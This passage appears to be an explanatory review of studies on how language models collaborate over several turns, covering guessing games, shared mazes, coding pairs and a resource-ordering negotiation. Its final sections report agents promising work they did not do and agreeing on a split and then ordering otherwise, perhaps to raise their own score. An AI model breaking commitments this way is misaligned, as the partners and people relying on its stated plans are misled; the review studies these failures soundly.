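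Results were mixed on the questions about two pictures (COVR). With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.5% with 2 turns to 58.8% with 16. Without thinking, it rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. With 1,000 questions, the fall could easily be due to chance, but the rise probably isn't. Scores with and without thinking were about the same at 16 turns, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that private reasoning and dialogue may sometimes serve the same purpose.

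In chess, the thinking models did best, and the Gemini models without thinking improved somewhat with more turns. The other three stayed near 50%, the score expected from guessing. A good player hardly needs multiple turns, because pieces only ever leave the board and reporting how many are left usually solves the task in one short message. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to find this strategy, and it sometimes miscounted. For a player that counts correctly, chess is close to level 1, so flat scores would be weak evidence about how well a model uses dialogue.

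Only the name-game showed large gains from extra turns, and even these are misleading. The models mostly proposed one person per turn until they found a match. In a list of 25, one proposal has a 4% chance of being the shared person, while eight different proposals have a 32% chance, not counting the partner's proposals. The random guesser that beat all but one of the models with 16 turns improved in much the same way. The models also did badly with 2 turns because they still proposed only one person, although 128 tokens would have been enough to list all 25 first names.

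One of the published games also contains a subtler mistake. Ana says she knows two people born under Leo, one of whom works at Tesla, and then asks whether Ben knows an Ethan who works at Tesla. Ben would naturally conclude that Ethan is the Leo who works there. But Ethan is a Cancer, and Ana has changed the subject without saying so.

Newer versions of Gemini Flash show similar trends. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried Gemini 3.5 Flash with a fixed length per turn, so that more turns also meant more words. The model still did not improve consistently on the three games with pictures, but it did improve at chess, where the extra words allowed a fuller description of the board. The tests don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

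### Deference, density and coherence

Eisenstein and colleagues report strong evidence against the possibility that the models deferred to each other too easily and so failed to use their private information. They examined eight-turn chess games, in which a player sometimes suggests an answer before committing to it. Of the suggestions that the partner accepted, 90% were correct for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 95% for Pro, compared with overall success rates of 83.4% and 91.4%.

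It seems weaker than that. The models were usually right about chess, so even an uncritical partner would mostly have accepted correct suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, Pro accepted it about half the time, and Flash did so more often. The test also covers only chess, whereas extra turns did the most harm in image selection. The models did sound deferential at times. In one game, a player apologised for misspeaking and then repeated the claim it had apologised for. But a model acting as judge found uncritical agreement, or acceptance of an unsupported claim, in 16% to 20% of chess games for both strong and weak players, so this habit doesn't explain why some did better.

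Success had no consistent relation to *lexical density*, which was used to test a second possibility, that the models wasted their few words. Lexical density is 100 times the share of words that carry content, times a score for how much new vocabulary each turn adds. Gemma's chess messages were the densest, with phrases like "strong central pawn structure", but it scored no better than chance.

The third explanation is that the conversations lacked direction. Eisenstein and colleagues measured *coherence* by checking whether each turn stayed on the same people or things as the one before:

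coherence = 3*C* + 2*R* + *S*

*C* is the share of turns that keep the same topic in the most prominent position, *R* the share that keep it but make something else more prominent, and *S* the share that move smoothly to a new topic. Abrupt changes add nothing to the score, so it ranges from 0 to 3. In one sample conversation about a bowl of pasta, two of the seven transitions counted towards *C*, two towards *R* and one towards *S*, which gives (3×2 + 2×2 + 1×1)/7 ≈ 1.6. In a sample name-game between two copies of Qwen, every change was abrupt and the score was 0.

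Among models without thinking, the stronger ones were generally more coherent. But thinking lowered coherence even where it raised success. Empty patterns, such as "Do you know a Pisces?" followed by "I don't know a Pisces," also raise the coherence score. Lack of direction may still be part of the problem, but this measure can't establish that.

### How people compare

In an earlier collection of spoken conversations, pairs of people did a task much like MD3 and chose the right photograph 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models. Each pair averaged 5.5 turns of 10.6 words, or about 60 words per photograph. Their density was 25, against 40 to 70 for the models, because people say "okay" and "um" a lot. Their coherence was 0.86, higher than every model's except Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking.

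The comparison is rough. The people had 12 wrong photographs to rule out, which made their task harder, but they never had to consider that none might match, which made it easier. They could talk about each photograph for as long as they liked, though they were trying to get through as many as possible in five minutes. They were also speaking, so short turns and quick confirmations took little effort.

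Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that people also used tokens more efficiently, but this depends on how one counts. Sixty words are nearly 80 of the models' tokens, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped before its fourth 16-token turn on average, the pair had used fewer than 64. People were clearly more accurate, but they talked more than the model did in that condition, and their advantage was that they carried on until they knew the answer.

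### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on a maze task. Two copies of a model each see a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half of the squares hidden, and they must agree on every move. As a control, a single copy gets both maps and solves the maze alone, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from piecing the maps together. A pair's score is the share of the route it completes, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

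Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone. Agreeing on moves one at a time may explain some of this, but the transcripts also contain plain misunderstandings. In one, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and its partner read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither copy could detect the mismatch from the first few references. MapTask speakers could miss a misunderstanding in the same way when one map had two meadows.

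The opening message had a large effect on scores. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 tended to begin by fixing a coordinate system, stating where the maze started and asking for the missing squares. When it went second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially raised the scores of two weaker models that then played on without it. This message can't have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze.

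Davidson and colleagues had other models label 50 games for each of 53 pairings. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75, while those that went step by step scored 0.47. Planning was associated with better scores only when the players had shared and merged their maps. Its estimated effect was +0.24 when they had done both fully and about zero (−0.04) when they had done neither. These are correlations, and stronger models do more planning and more map-sharing, though the analysis adjusts for model strength. The results suggest that common ground and planning are hard to separate in a maze, because players can't plan a route across squares they don't know about.

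GPT-5 did almost as well in pairs as it did alone, even on larger mazes. Its few failures on the standard mazes came from the program that read the answers. So working in pairs doesn't have to hurt performance, at least when a capable model talks to a copy of itself about a small grid.

### What a turn can carry

Turns are worth little if each one says too little. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this for a simple game. Ana sees the first and third of three coins, and Ben sees the second. Each coin counts as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the probability that the answer is "yes" is

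0.5 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

Suppose the coins are heads, tails, heads. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so "no" is the better answer.

| Turn | Sending only a best guess | Sending a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.70 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.55 |
| Ana | Yes | 0.45 |

When Ben says only "yes", Ana learns nothing, because he would have said it whichever way his coin had landed. If he gives the number 0.55 instead, she can infer that the coin landed tails, and she changes her mind. If they share only their guesses, the pair ends on the worse answer in a quarter of cases, however long they talk. An "ok" that a partner would say in any case is as uninformative as Ben's "yes".

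Shi and colleagues then had GPT-5 and three smaller OpenAI models solve mazes by passing each other either a move or a set of probabilities. Passing the models' stated probabilities mostly worked no better than passing a move alone, because the probabilities did not match how often the models were right. After a small network corrected the probabilities using mazes with known solutions, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

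Part of this gain has little to do with the partner. The mazes run from top left to bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Overruling every "up" or "left" worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. The two small models that could also send each other unrestricted text solved almost no mazes that way, although GPT-5.4-nano solves over 85% of them when it sees the whole map.

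### Assistants that seldom ask

o3's opening message asked its partner for the missing squares. In ordinary use, assistants seldom ask for anything. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had GPT-3.5 write the next message at points in human conversations where a teacher, supporter or persuader was about to speak. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. They blame part of this on training models to produce the answers that people prefer.

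*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real chats with assistants. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified in 6%. Users also made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as assistants. In 45% of their turns, instead of asking, assistants gave more than the user had reasonably requested.

The 2% is less bad than it sounds, because human assistants in a third set of conversations, mostly about bookings, asked for clarification just as rarely. But users corrected the programs in 18% of turns and the human assistants in 3%. The tasks differed, and a booking leaves less room for doubt than a request for a story, but the programs apparently needed to ask more often than they did. Misunderstandings also tended to continue, as a user's first message had a 12% chance of being an attempt to fix one,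 and after one such message the chance for the next was 30%.

### Two programmers, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in software. Two agents each add a different feature to the same program, working on separate copies and messaging each other whenever they like. They succeed if their changes can be merged and the result passes the tests for both features. On 652 such tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Unlike the single agent, which could see all of its own changes, the paired agents had to describe theirs to each other.

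Messages reduced clashes between the two agents' changes but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents were good at telling each other which lines they would edit. Clashes occurred in 29.4% of games where an agent opened with a plan and in 51.5% of the others. But two agents could divide up the lines perfectly and still fail because they hadn't discussed which values their code should use.

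The researchers read 50 failed attempts closely and sorted the causes:

- In 42%, an agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but its partner went on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to pass on information or to answer questions.

With only 50 cases, the order of these causes is uncertain. The first is still striking, because one agent told the other where it would insert a piece of code, and the other wrote its own part as though that code would not be there.

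### Which failures concern the partner's beliefs

We can sort these failures by asking whether the agent would have made the same mistake if it had known exactly what its partner knew and thought. If not, the failure concerned the partner's beliefs. If it probably would have, the failure was in planning or in carrying out the plan.

| Failure | Task | Mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (row, column) as (column, row) | Mazes | Partner's beliefs |
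| Bringing up Ethan in a misleading way | Name-game | Partner's beliefs |
| Answering an unclear request without asking | Chats with users | Partner's beliefs |
| Ignoring work that the partner has announced | Coding | Partner's beliefs |
| Answering after two short descriptions | Image selection | Planning |
| Proposing one person at a time | Name-game | Planning |
| Not doing what one promised | Coding | Planning |

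Some of these could be interpreted either way. For instance, a guesser that stops early may wrongly believe that the describer has nothing more to add.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, came close to running this thought experiment. Two agents buy materials from a shared stock for private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. They exchange up to five messages each, then order at the same time. If the orders exceed the stock, neither scores. The game is at least level 3 by MT-PingEval's definition. Each model could find the best joint plan alone when it had all the information.

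Talking helped a great deal here. Where the projects conflicted most, silent pairs earned 18.0% of the best possible joint score, while pairs that talked earned 63.2%. MT-PingEval compares many turns with few, not with silence, so this result doesn't contradict it.

For one pairing, GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash, Yao and colleagues then showed each agent the other's projects before the conversation started.

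| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with mistaken ideas about the partner | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor plans that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Orders that exceeded the stock | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |

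Mistaken ideas about the partner almost vanished, and the average score rose by about 6 points. But pairs found the best plan no more often than before. Agents still agreed on a split and then ordered something else. In some cases an agent worked out its order from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the split it had proposed. Pairs also became more likely to settle on a mediocre plan and stick to it.

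This is the best evidence that planning and commitment fail separately from beliefs about the partner, but it has weaknesses. A language model assigned the labels in the first two rows and agreed only moderately with human annotators. Each agent also had its own score, so one that broke an agreement may have been trying to raise that score rather than losing track of the agreement. In a smaller test where the agents could also see each other's rewards, they found the best plan in 64.6% of rounds, the highest rate in the study, but this test had only 12 games.
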